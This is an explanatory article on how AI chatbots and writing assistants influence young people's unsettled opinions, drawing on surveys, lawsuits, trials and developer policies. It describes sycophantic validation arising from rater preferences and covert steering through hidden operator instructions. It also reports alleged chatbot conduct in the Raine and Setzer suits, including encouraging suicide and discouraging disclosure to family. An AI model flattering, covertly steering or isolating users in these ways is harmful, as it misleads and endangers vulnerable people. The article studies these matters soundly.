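# How AI emotional-support chats and writing assistants shape opinions that are still forming, and when that influence is wrong

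## Chatbots, writing assistants and people whose views are still forming

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini hold conversations on almost any subject, including the user's own feelings. Writing assistants such as Grammarly correct, rewrite or continue a text while someone works on it. Both now run on language models, which generate text by predicting which words come next. People often use these tools before they have decided what they think, and many of those people are children or teenagers. Psychologists, philosophers and lawmakers disagree about how much the tools shape these users' beliefs and when that influence is wrong.

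A fifteen-year-old can't sleep because she is unsure whether a friend wronged her by passing on something she said in confidence. A little after midnight, she tells a chatbot what happened and asks what it thinks. It replies within seconds that her hurt makes sense and that a good friend would have kept the secret. The reply leaves out the friend's side because she didn't include it. She closes the app angry and fairly certain that her friend wronged her.

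A student writing an essay on the death penalty has typed "Capital punishment is". His writing assistant suggests "wrong because courts sometimes execute innocent people", and he accepts. His next three paragraphs will defend that claim, which he did not hold when he sat down. The sentence is reasonable, and he might have written it himself a minute later, but he might also have argued the opposite.

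Both scenes are invented, but teenagers describe similar experiences. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old Texan who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" In the same story, a 17-year-old from Massachusetts runs her essays through Grammarly or ChatGPT to get something like a grade, then revises them based on the feedback.

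The girl is having a support chat, a conversation with a chatbot about feelings, relationships or personal problems, whether or not a company sells the product as therapy. Some people have these chats with a companion chatbot, which is designed to play a lasting friend, partner or character. The boy is co-writing, which means he writes a text while an AI suggests words, sentences or ideas.

### Unsettled opinions and formative years

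The phrase "formative stage" has two senses. It can mean the period before a person settles on an opinion, which can come at any age, as when a sixty-year-old reads about a ballot measure for the first time. It can also mean the years from childhood to early adulthood, when a person's outlook takes shape. The boy with the essay is in a formative stage in both senses. A seventeen-year-old who has argued against the death penalty since she was twelve is in her formative years, but her opinion on that subject is already settled.

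Most experimenters in this field recruited adults. Their results can show how AI changes an unsettled opinion, but not whether young people respond more strongly. The age limits for adolescence are also loose. Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, define it as ages 10 to 24, a range that includes many people with jobs and children.

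A person's beliefs, attitudes and self-concept can all shift. A belief is something the person takes to be true, for instance that courts have executed innocent people. An attitude is how far a person is for or against something, and researchers usually measure it on a rating scale, say from 1 (strongly against the death penalty) to 7 (strongly for it). A person's beliefs can change while their attitude stays the same. For example, a student may learn about wrongful executions, believe all of it and still circle 6. Self-concept is what a person believes about their own traits, abilities and character. The girl's self-concept would shift if, after a month of midnight chats, she came to see herself as too trusting.

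Opinions that are still forming are hard to measure. Someone who has never thought about capital punishment will probably choose the midpoint of a rating scale, and so will someone who has thought about it for years and is torn. If a chatbot moves both of them by one point, the first may have formed an opinion and the second may have settled on a side, but their scores change by the same amount.

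Persuasion is the attempt to change someone's belief or attitude through communication, with good arguments or bad ones. Steering is a broader term for any influence that pushes a user towards a particular view, intended or not. The grey sentence steers the boy even if nobody at the software company has a view on executions. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it, though accounts differ on the exact test.

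### How an AI comes to lean one way

A model's lean toward certain opinions starts with its training text. Developers feed the model an enormous quantity of writing, from web pages, books and other sources, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well how each passage continues. In the process, the model also learns which opinions are common in the text. If most writers in that text who begin "Capital punishment is" go on to condemn it, condemnation becomes the likelier continuation, and a writing assistant that runs on the model will tend to offer it. The text overrepresents people who publish a lot, and it contains far more English than Swahili. Developers also filter it, and outsiders can seldom check how. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, point out that little is public about the training data behind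 chatbots that give mental health advice.

A model trained only to predict text converses poorly, so developers also train it on approval. Raters, or sometimes the product's own users, compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. In the standard method, developers then fit a scoring program to those picks and adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Developers increasingly have another AI do some of the comparing by following written guidelines, so those picks depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the guidelines.

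Suppose raters see many pairs of equally accurate replies to the girl's message. In each pair, one reply takes her side and the other asks what the friend might say, and raters prefer the side-taking reply 55 times in 100. The scoring program turns that split into a score gap of about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55/45. Training then multiplies the odds of the side-taking reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behavior. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that used to take her side half the time would take it about 88% of the time, if training ran to its theoretical limit. The 55 is made up, but the calculation is standard for this method. It explains how raters' mild preference for agreement can grow into sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of its user beyond what the facts warrant.

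The company also chooses a default personality, which is most of what customers pay for in a companion chatbot. Staff write a description of that personality, perhaps warm and even-handed about politics, and train the model to fit it. A warm chatbot will comfort the girl before it questions her. An even-handed one will give the boy a case for each side. That is also a choice, because it presents the death penalty as an open question, and most users would be appalled if the chatbot treated slavery the same way.

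Whoever offers the chatbot to users adds instructions last. A company or school that builds on someone else's model can place text before every conversation, and the user normally never sees it. A school might instruct the assistant to ask pupils for their own thesis before it suggests anything. A campaign group might instruct it to favour abolition. The same model can therefore lean one way in a homework app and another in a companion app. The user's own words also influence the response. The girl's account is one-sided, and any suggestion the boy gets will tend to match the tone of what he has already written.

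The campaign group steers deliberately, because someone there chose a direction and wrote it down. In the rating example, the girl is pushed even though nobody chose a direction. Other cases are less clear, such as a company that finds a lean in its own tests and leaves it in because users like it. Intention affects who deserves blame and how the problem could be discovered. An outsider who obtained the campaign group's instructions could see the bias in them, whereas the raters' taste for agreement shows up only when someone tests a large number of replies. But intention does not settle whether the influence is bad. Few parents would object to a school deliberately steering students by telling its chatbot to discourage bullying.

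### Who uses these tools

McBain and colleagues, a team based largely at the research organisation RAND, have run two surveys on young Americans' use of chatbots for emotional support. In November 2025 they asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever gone to an AI chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. They found that 19.2% had, equivalent to an estimated 8 million young Americans. Among those users, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, 63.3% had told no one that they had asked for it, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult.

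The percentages about users are based on fewer than 200 people. The 91.7% "helpful" figure combines the two thirds of users who chose "somewhat" with the quarter who chose "very", so the praise is weaker than it sounds. McBain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the approval may be a response to flattery. A satisfaction question can't separate that from approval of good advice.

In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) reported a figure of 13.1% from the team's earlier survey. The later paper treats the interval as a year, but the earlier survey ran in February and March 2025, so the rise took eight or nine months. The questions also differed slightly, with one using the term "generative AI" and the other "AI chatbot".

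The rise looks less dramatic when frequency is considered. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought this kind of advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the later one. These monthly users made up between 8% and 9% of all young people both times, so nearly all the growth was in people who sought advice less often. The growth also seems to have come from the younger group. Among 18- to 21-year-olds, use rose only slightly, from 22.2% to 24.1%, while the published numbers imply that it roughly doubled among 12- to 17-year-olds, from about 8% to about 16%. The earlier survey had only 147 people in the older group, so that split could easily be off by several points.

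Okechukwu and colleagues surveyed 24,132 students in English secondary schools and colleges between February and May 2025, and 2.7% had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The American survey from around the same time gave 13.1%. Age seems to account for a good part of this gap, because the English students were younger, at 14 on average. Among Americans under 18, the figure that spring was about 8%, which is still well above the English one.

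The wording of the questions probably explains much of the rest. The Americans heard examples of chatbots and then said whether they had ever asked one for advice when they were in a bad mood. The English students saw a list of sources of mental health support, from information websites to specialist services, and marked the ones they had used in the past year. A student who asked ChatGPT about a quarrel may well not think of that as mental health support, and Okechukwu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be conservative. The country may matter too, but these surveys can't show whether it does, because their questions differed so much and the English schools were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and were not a random sample. Wording also partly explains the gap in satisfaction. Only 55.9% of the English users called the support helpful, but their scale had no "somewhat helpful"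 option.

Other American figures vary in the same way. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from autumn 2025, found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, found that nearly three in five students in its sample had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. The sample of more than 5,500 came from schools already enrolled in the charity's programmes, and a stressed pupil who asked for help with algebra might count under that wording. Nearly a third of the same students had used AI for advice on relationships or solving problems, which is closer to what the girl was doing.

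Estimates of how many young people use AI for emotional support vary widely between surveys. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist, told NPR that roughly as many children now seem to use AI for emotional support as for homework. The charity's numbers fit that, but Pew found that 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, more than four times the share who had sought emotional support from them. The range is even wider among AI users of all ages. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates of the share using AI for mental health ran from 3% to 70%.

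Counts of any chatbot use are higher, but they are little guide to how many young people confide in chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 by the institute's parent organisation, the American nonprofit Common Sense Media. By age 9, 36% had used a chatbot or companion, and by 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots, 73% had. Nominet's *AI and young people's Everyday lives* puts the figure for British 8- to 17-year-olds at 97%, but that includes use of voice assistants such as Alexa and the AI summaries on search pages.

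Many teenagers use AI for schoolwork, including writing. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that 51% of 2,087 British teenagers had used AI for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023. In the Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that 35% of American teenagers had used a chatbot to help edit something they had written for school, and that one in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Common Sense Media (2026) found that the 1,017 American teenagers it surveyed in spring 2026 used AI for direct answers nearly as often as for brainstorming or checking their work.

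Most university students are adults, but they are still in their formative years. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 British undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 94% had used AI in preparing assessed work. A quarter had included AI-generated text after editing it, and 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% two years earlier (these categories overlap). The finding most relevant to opinion is that 39% had used AI to structure their thoughts. In the same survey, 15% used AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness, and 8% used it for AI-only counselling.

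None of these surveys distinguishes between using AI to correct a comma and accepting an opinion it suggests. The boy who accepted the grey sentence might tell a pollster that he had used AI to edit, or that he had not used it at all. The surveys therefore can't show how many students have taken on a view in that way. It is similarly hard to count the people who have taken on a view from a support chat, because those chats are secret. A separate survey by the Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 24 had used AI for their mental health, and that 65% of those users did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

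That last figure is part of why people disagree about whether AI should have this role. Without a chatbot, some of these users may have nobody to talk to at midnight, while others may have a parent down the hall. The boy would have a blank page. People also disagree about how AI should behave in the role. Some want it to stay neutral to protect the user's epistemic autonomy, the ability to form and revise beliefs through one's own reasoning. Others want it to teach honesty or kindness, as a good adult would, but they have to explain how that differs from indoctrination, which is teaching that makes a person's belief unresponsive to evidence or argument.

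## Whether young people should confide in AI at all

If a troubled fifteen-year-old shouldn't confide in a chatbot at all, how it should behave with her matters less. In April 2025, Common Sense Media advised that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots, after its testers got several of them to produce sexual role-play and dangerous advice. In November 2025, it also judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for teenagers who want mental health support.

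The American Psychological Association (APA) takes a narrower position. In a June 2025 advisory, it warned that adolescents question a bot's accuracy and motives less than adults do, and it asked developers for safeguards. In a second advisory that November, it told people not to substitute chatbots or wellness apps for a qualified professional, which would still allow a teenager to talk to a chatbot about a quarrel.

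### Power without duties

Critics start with the business model. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising does better when users come back, and a chatbot that remembers a girl's quarrel and asks about it the next evening gives her a reason to. In *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026) draw on their clinical work with adolescents and describe chatbots as designed to simulate empathy and keep people engaged. In time the girl tells the chatbot things she tells nobody else and gives its answers as much weight as a close friend's.

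Unlike a school counsellor, a chatbot has no licence to lose and no duty to act if a young person is in danger. Its maker may not accept that it offers care. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, and accused it of marketing a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. Adults who might step in seldom know about these chats, since most of the young users in RAND's later survey had told no one about them.

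Few parents would forbid a child to confide in a diary or a best friend, even though these, like chatbots, have no professional licence. Critics can answer that a diary doesn't reply, and that a friend who gives terrible advice has to face the child afterwards. Nobody at the chatbot's maker ever meets the child, and a flaw in the model reaches everyone who brings it the same problem.

The complaint about secrecy seems weaker. A boy who is afraid to tell his parents he is gay may confide in a chatbot because they can't see the chat, and he would probably stop if they could. The same privacy can hide the fact that a child is in danger, which is a reason for some adult to hear about emergencies but not much of a reason for parents to read everything.

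These premises show that if confiding in a chatbot did harm, little would stop it. They don't show that it does harm.

### The right to an open future

A child could also be reasonably happy after years of such chats and still have lost something. The best-known argument for taking that kind of loss seriously is in the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980).

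Feinberg begins by sorting rights by who holds them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be beaten. Only children hold rights that come from dependence, such as the right to be fed. Only adults can exercise rights of free choice, for example over religion, work or marriage. A six-year-old can't exercise these yet, but other people can already violate them by removing a choice before she is old enough to make it. Feinberg gives the example of an infant who can't yet walk. Someone who destroys the use of its legs takes away its later freedom to walk where it likes.

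Feinberg calls these rights "rights-in-trust", because adults have to keep them safe for the person the child will become. Together they make up the right to an open future. A parent's or a state's plans for a child must therefore give way when they would close important options early, and the child's consent doesn't settle the matter. Feinberg applied this to Amish parents who had won the right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He argued that the children's interest in choosing a different life later should be weighed alongside their parents' religious freedom.

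Feinberg's argument that children have a right to an open future also applies to chatbots. Suppose a girl accepts one chatbot's interpretation of every quarrel she has from age 13 to 17. She may reach adulthood with fewer friends and little practice in judging people for herself. She agreed to each conversation, but the right belongs to the adult she becomes, who may wish that someone had intervened.

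The standard objection is that every upbringing closes options. The philosopher Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that keeping them all open is neither possible nor desirable. Parents who start a child on the violin at five leave her less time for gymnastics, and parents who let her sample everything close off whatever takes early devotion. Feinberg himself saw a related problem: the adult whose choices we are protecting is partly a product of her upbringing, so we can't consult her wishes to decide how to bring her up. He answered that a child shows her own inclinations early, and that parents who work with them let her take a growing part in shaping who she becomes.

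I think a more modest version of the right survives the objection, though it proves less. It entitles a child to a decent range of possible lives and to the abilities she needs to leave the one she was given, such as questioning what she has heard and making new friends. A chatbot would wrong her if it discouraged her from talking to anyone else, but not just by influencing her.

### What the courts have and haven't found

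Some bereaved parents say that chatbots harmed their children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had been having long conversations on Character.AI with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life and that the companies had been careless towards children. She also argued for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves negligence.

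In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In a ruling of this kind, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the judge did not find that they were true. The company asked to appeal at once, arguing that its users have a constitutional right to receive information from AI, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

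In January 2026, before any trial or appeal had decided the matter, the companies agreed to settle Garcia's suit along with related ones from Colorado, New York and Texas. The court dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The settlement left open whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026, and *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the Garcia suit as settled.

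Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and became his closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, and argued in a November court filing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still say harmful things in the next message. The case was still pending when Nolan wrote in January 2026, with no finding on what caused Adam's death.

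More suits have followed. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, filed three against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight separate investigations.

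Chat transcripts can show that a product failed badly with a particular child, but not how often such failures occur or what would have happened without the product. The lawsuits could still change the argument, because a company that has to pay for its chatbot's bad advice has taken on something like a confidant's duties. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability here. He argues that courts see the harm in front of them and miss the benefits spread across everyone else, so heavy liability could keep useful systems off the market.

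### Why some clinicians want AI to have the role

Those benefits are the main argument for letting young people confide in AI. Its defenders point out that therapy exists to change beliefs. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient who is sure that everyone despises her writes the thought down, lists the evidence for and against it, and tries out a less bleak one. If she leaves with the same beliefs, the therapy has failed. So a chatbot's influence on a young person's view of herself can't be an objection in itself, or it would rule out therapists too. Critics reply that therapists agree on the goal with their patients, use methods that have been through trials, and work under supervision. This is a good reply to anyone who defends ChatGPT as it stands, but it doesn't rule out a chatbot that met similar conditions.

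Many distressed young people get no care. In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and health, roughly two in five adolescents who had been through a major depressive episode in the past year had received no treatment. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, write that hundreds of millions of people worldwide lack adequate access to mental health care. They warn of a public health crisis if people come to rely on unregulated chatbots. But they also note that up to 96% of users abandon digital mental health programmes that have no human guide, and that generative chatbots keep people engaged. Critics object to that engagement, but it could also keep a patient in treatment.

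Withholding help also shapes a young person. The girl who closes the app at midnight may judge her friend just as harshly, or more so. A sixteen-year-old whose depression keeps him out of school loses options every month, and Feinberg argued that adults should prevent such losses. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, even lawyers for the families told Fortune they worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect children who had come to depend on the chatbots.

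All this supports confiding in AI only if it helps, or at least does better than whatever the young person would have had otherwise. Moore and colleagues open their warning with an imagined girl who feels calmer after twenty minutes with a chatbot and falls asleep. They accept that this happens, but worry that most teenagers do it with general-purpose products that nobody has validated for emotional support.

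### Trials on symptoms and well-being

The strongest result so far comes from adults. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by a team at Dartmouth College, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points on the waitlist.

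To compare trials that used different scales, researchers usually convert such gaps into standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Heinz and colleagues reported effects of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, about 0.8 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms. These effects are mostly large, but clinicians in the trial read every message for safety. Bockting and colleagues doubt that this could be done at scale, and no clinician does it when a teenager uses ChatGPT alone.

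A waitlist comparison shows that people did better with the chatbot than they would have done by waiting for it. People tend to sign up for help when they feel worst and then drift back towards normal, and students' moods follow the exam calendar. The comparison accounts for both effects because they also occur on the waitlist. The waitlist group improved by 2.6 points, so over two fifths of the improvement among Therabot users would probably have come anyway.

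But people on a waitlist know they are going without treatment. Some put off looking for other help because they expect to be treated later, and none get the attention and hope that come with starting something new. Comparing a treatment with a waitlist therefore tends to exaggerate its benefit, and it can't show whether a chatbot works better than a diary, a simpler app or a weekly phone call. For a teenager whose real alternative is nothing, though, it is close to the right comparison.

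The largest American trial with young people also used a waitlist. Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* reprints the abstract, by Julie Cachia and colleagues. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three institutions to an AI well-being app called Flourish or a waitlist for six weeks in autumn 2024. The app users reported more positive feelings, more resilience and less loneliness. On mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure of how well life is going), the app seems mainly to have protected them from a decline. The differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce them, but they could still be too small to notice in daily life.

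Chinese researchers did report effect sizes, in a trial of a companion chatbot on the video app Douyin. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) includes the trial in its review of studies of people aged 11 to 24. The trial had 657 participants, aged about 21 on average, and compared the chatbot with a waitlist. The effect on depression works out at roughly 0.25 standard deviations after two weeks and 0.14 after four. Anxiety had not improved at two weeks but had improved slightly at four. These participants had milder symptoms than those in the Therabot trial, so they had less room to improve, and the chatbot offered company more than treatment.

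Only one study in the review measured mental health in school-age children. It followed 116 Americans aged 10 to 18, with an average age of 14, who used an app called Alongside, which combines scripted exercises with a language model. Their distress fell slightly after a month, but the improvement was gone by the third month. Depression and anxiety didn't change significantly in the group as a whole, but hopelessness improved moderately by the third month. The study had no comparison group, so neither the improvements nor the lack of them can be attributed to the app, because teenagers can change a good deal over three months of a school year without it.

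A small South Korean trial came closest to isolating the chatbot's effect. All 75 students got a to-do-list app, and one group's version included a chatbot named Moa. The students with Moa procrastinated less but were no less stressed, and 39% of those who talked to it complained of illogical replies.

Høgsdal and colleagues found that none of the five studies they reviewed had measured harm systematically, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. All five apps had safety features such as crisis detection or links to emergency help, and one of them, Alongside, also had human oversight.

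### Loneliness after a month of talking

Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it, by about 7.6 points from a starting average of 36.6. The drop shrank a little over the week. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in the same set of experiments, a single 15-minute chat with a warm, empathetic version helped about as much as talking to a person. A version that was only helpful reduced loneliness less, and a deliberately useless one didn't reduce it at all, so the relief came from more than having something to do.

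People can feel better after a chat with an AI and still be lonelier by the end of the month, as the largest experiment on regular use found. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that they rated the conversations as pleasant.

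Before collecting the data, the three economists wrote down two opposite predictions in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026). Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words and so support their friendships, or they might keep people's minds on their problems and take the place of company. The results favour the second prediction, and the economists can't have invented that explanation to fit them, because they had written it down in advance.

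It is less clear how much this should worry a parent. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to complete the experiment, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. By the same calculation, 12,365 people are enough to detect an effect of about 0.05, which might be a tenth of a point on a ten-point life-satisfaction scale. An experiment this large can establish the direction of an effect too small for any individual to notice.

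The participants were also adults from an online panel who talked because the researchers had asked them to, whereas the girl opened the app because something was wrong. Being told to discuss one's feelings every day might encourage brooding even if people wrote in a notebook instead, and the French experiment had no notebook group for comparison. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants to report how many days they had followed the instruction.

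Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults, aged 40 on average, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Their study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly varied whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. The researchers had a record of the conversations but no group without AI. People assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, by about 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, which doesn't fit the view that confiding makes people dependent.

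Journalists and campaigners tend to quote a different finding from the same experiment, that heavier users were lonelier and saw less of other people. But the researchers did not assign how much each participant used ChatGPT, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to it more because they were lonely.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants on the computers of 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being didn't improve. Two weeks after the block ended, the gap in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

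This result supports the critics' fear that AI displaces people, but not their view that confiding is the cause. Only about 3% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had gone back to asking friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. If that explains the result, a rule against confiding in AI would not prevent most of the displacement.

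In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either messaging a supportive chatbot called Sam, messaging another student, or writing a short journal entry. The chatbot eased negative mood, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return that empathy to a person. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it.

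Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a Chinese study with a contrary result. Severely lonely students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, became less lonely than those who took part in standard support activities, and the difference was still there after five months. Perhaps the findings differ because a student with almost no company has little for a chatbot to displace, while a typical French adult has dinners with friends to lose. If so, a chatbot helps some of the most isolated people while making the average user slightly worse off. But this is a guess made after the fact and should be tested directly.

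### What would settle the dispute over benefit

The research still lacks a randomised trial in which teenagers use the products they actually confide in. Such a trial would need more than a waitlist for comparison. One group could use a general chatbot whenever they liked, another could text a trained person or a peer, and a third could keep a private diary. Researchers would follow them for a school year and record symptoms, loneliness, time with friends and whether they told an adult when something was seriously wrong. They would also have to recruit enough teenagers with no other care to analyse that group separately, because the two sides disagree most about them.

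Such a trial would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size that Zhao and colleagues found. It would also be unethical to leave a suicidal teenager with only a diary, so every group would need a route to emergency help, which would make the chatbot in the trial safer than the one on a teenager's phone. Researchers could avoid introducing AI to anyone new by taking it away for a few weeks from teenagers who already confide in it, but some of those teenagers might lose their only support.

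Even a trial of that size would provide little evidence about the disasters in the lawsuits. If none of 1,600 chatbot users were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500. JURIST reports OpenAI's estimate that some 1.2 million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. If ChatGPT failed 1 in 500 of them, that would be 2,400 people.

Bockting and colleagues propose a public register where families and clinicians could report rare harms, as they do for drugs. It would reveal patterns that no trial could, but it would miss suicides that a chatbot conversation prevented, because nobody can report those. To estimate both the deaths and the prevented suicides, independent researchers would need access to the companies' records, ideally from periods when a company had randomly given some users a more cautious version of its chatbot.

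Some results would change minds on both sides. If teenagers without other care did better with a chatbot than with a diary and saw their friends just as often, telling all of them to avoid chatbots would be hard to defend. If only texting a person made them less lonely, as with the first-year students, schools would do better to pay people to answer messages, at least during the hours when they can find someone to do it.

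## Whether a supportive AI should stay neutral or teach values

Even if chatbots help some teenagers and adults let them keep confiding in chatbots, someone still has to decide what a chatbot should do when the fifteen-year-old asks whether her friend wronged her. People who favour restraint would have it help her think through the quarrel and reach her own verdict. People who favour guidance would have it tell her, as a sensible aunt would, that friends should keep secrets, and probably add that one broken confidence doesn't make someone a bad friend.

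### The case for restraint

The American Counseling Association's *Code of Ethics* (2014) tells its members to know their own values and avoid imposing them on clients (section A.4.b). A counsellor can still question a client's belief that everyone despises her, because it can be checked against evidence, and he can help her work out what she wants from her marriage. But he may not use the sessions to win her over to his own view of divorce, or refer her to a colleague just because her values conflict with his.

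The usual reason for the rule is that the client is upset, depends on the counsellor's goodwill, and came for help with her marriage, not instruction in ethics. The same applies to the girl at midnight, who is also only fifteen. Scale strengthens the case for restraint, because a chatbot's leaning toward one view reaches everyone who brings it the same problem.

AI developers have written similar rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", because "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". OpenAI counts selective emphasis and omission as steering, and refusing to discuss a polarising subject as a kind of agenda. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views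 without taking a side. If someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the approved reply starts with "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when the user's feelings began to change.

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. One, quoted in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), is to "Treat teens like teens, neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". Most of the detail concerns dangers such as self-harm and sexual role-play, and the announcement includes little guidance on handling a teenager's unsettled opinions.

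*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later product that comes closer to that. The teenage version should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and it can answer a request for a quick homework solution with guiding questions. The boy with the death penalty essay might therefore get questions instead of the finished claim his writing assistant gave him. He would do more of the thinking, but questions can also steer him. "What if the court convicted the wrong man?" leads towards an essay against the death penalty, while "What does a murderer deserve?" leads towards one in favour of it.

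Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, takes a similar line on politics. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to be even-handed and, like most professionals who deal with the public, generally not to volunteer political opinions. They hope AI will "help people be smarter and saner, to reflect in ways they would endorse". They don't object to people relying on AI for advice, provided their trust tracks how reliable it is, as it does with a good encyclopedia. That condition is hard to meet in a support chat, because a girl who could catch a chatbot's mistake in algebra may never find out that it was wrong about her friend.

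Both documents describe intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### Patients who come to agree with their therapists

Research on therapy suggests that staying neutral is harder than promising to. In *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955), the psychologist David Rosenthal tested 12 patients' moral values on matters such as sex, aggression and authority before and after treatment, and compared them with their therapists' values. Patients who improved tended to move towards their therapists' values, while those who didn't improve tended to move away from them.

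Twelve patients is a tiny sample, but Beutler and Bergan also concluded in a 1991 review of the later research, *Value Change in Counseling and Psychotherapy*, that patients tend to adopt their therapists' values and that this goes along with improvement. Psychologists usually call this value convergence. Alan Tjeltveit argued in 1986 that "value conversion" would be more accurate, since it is mainly the patients who change.

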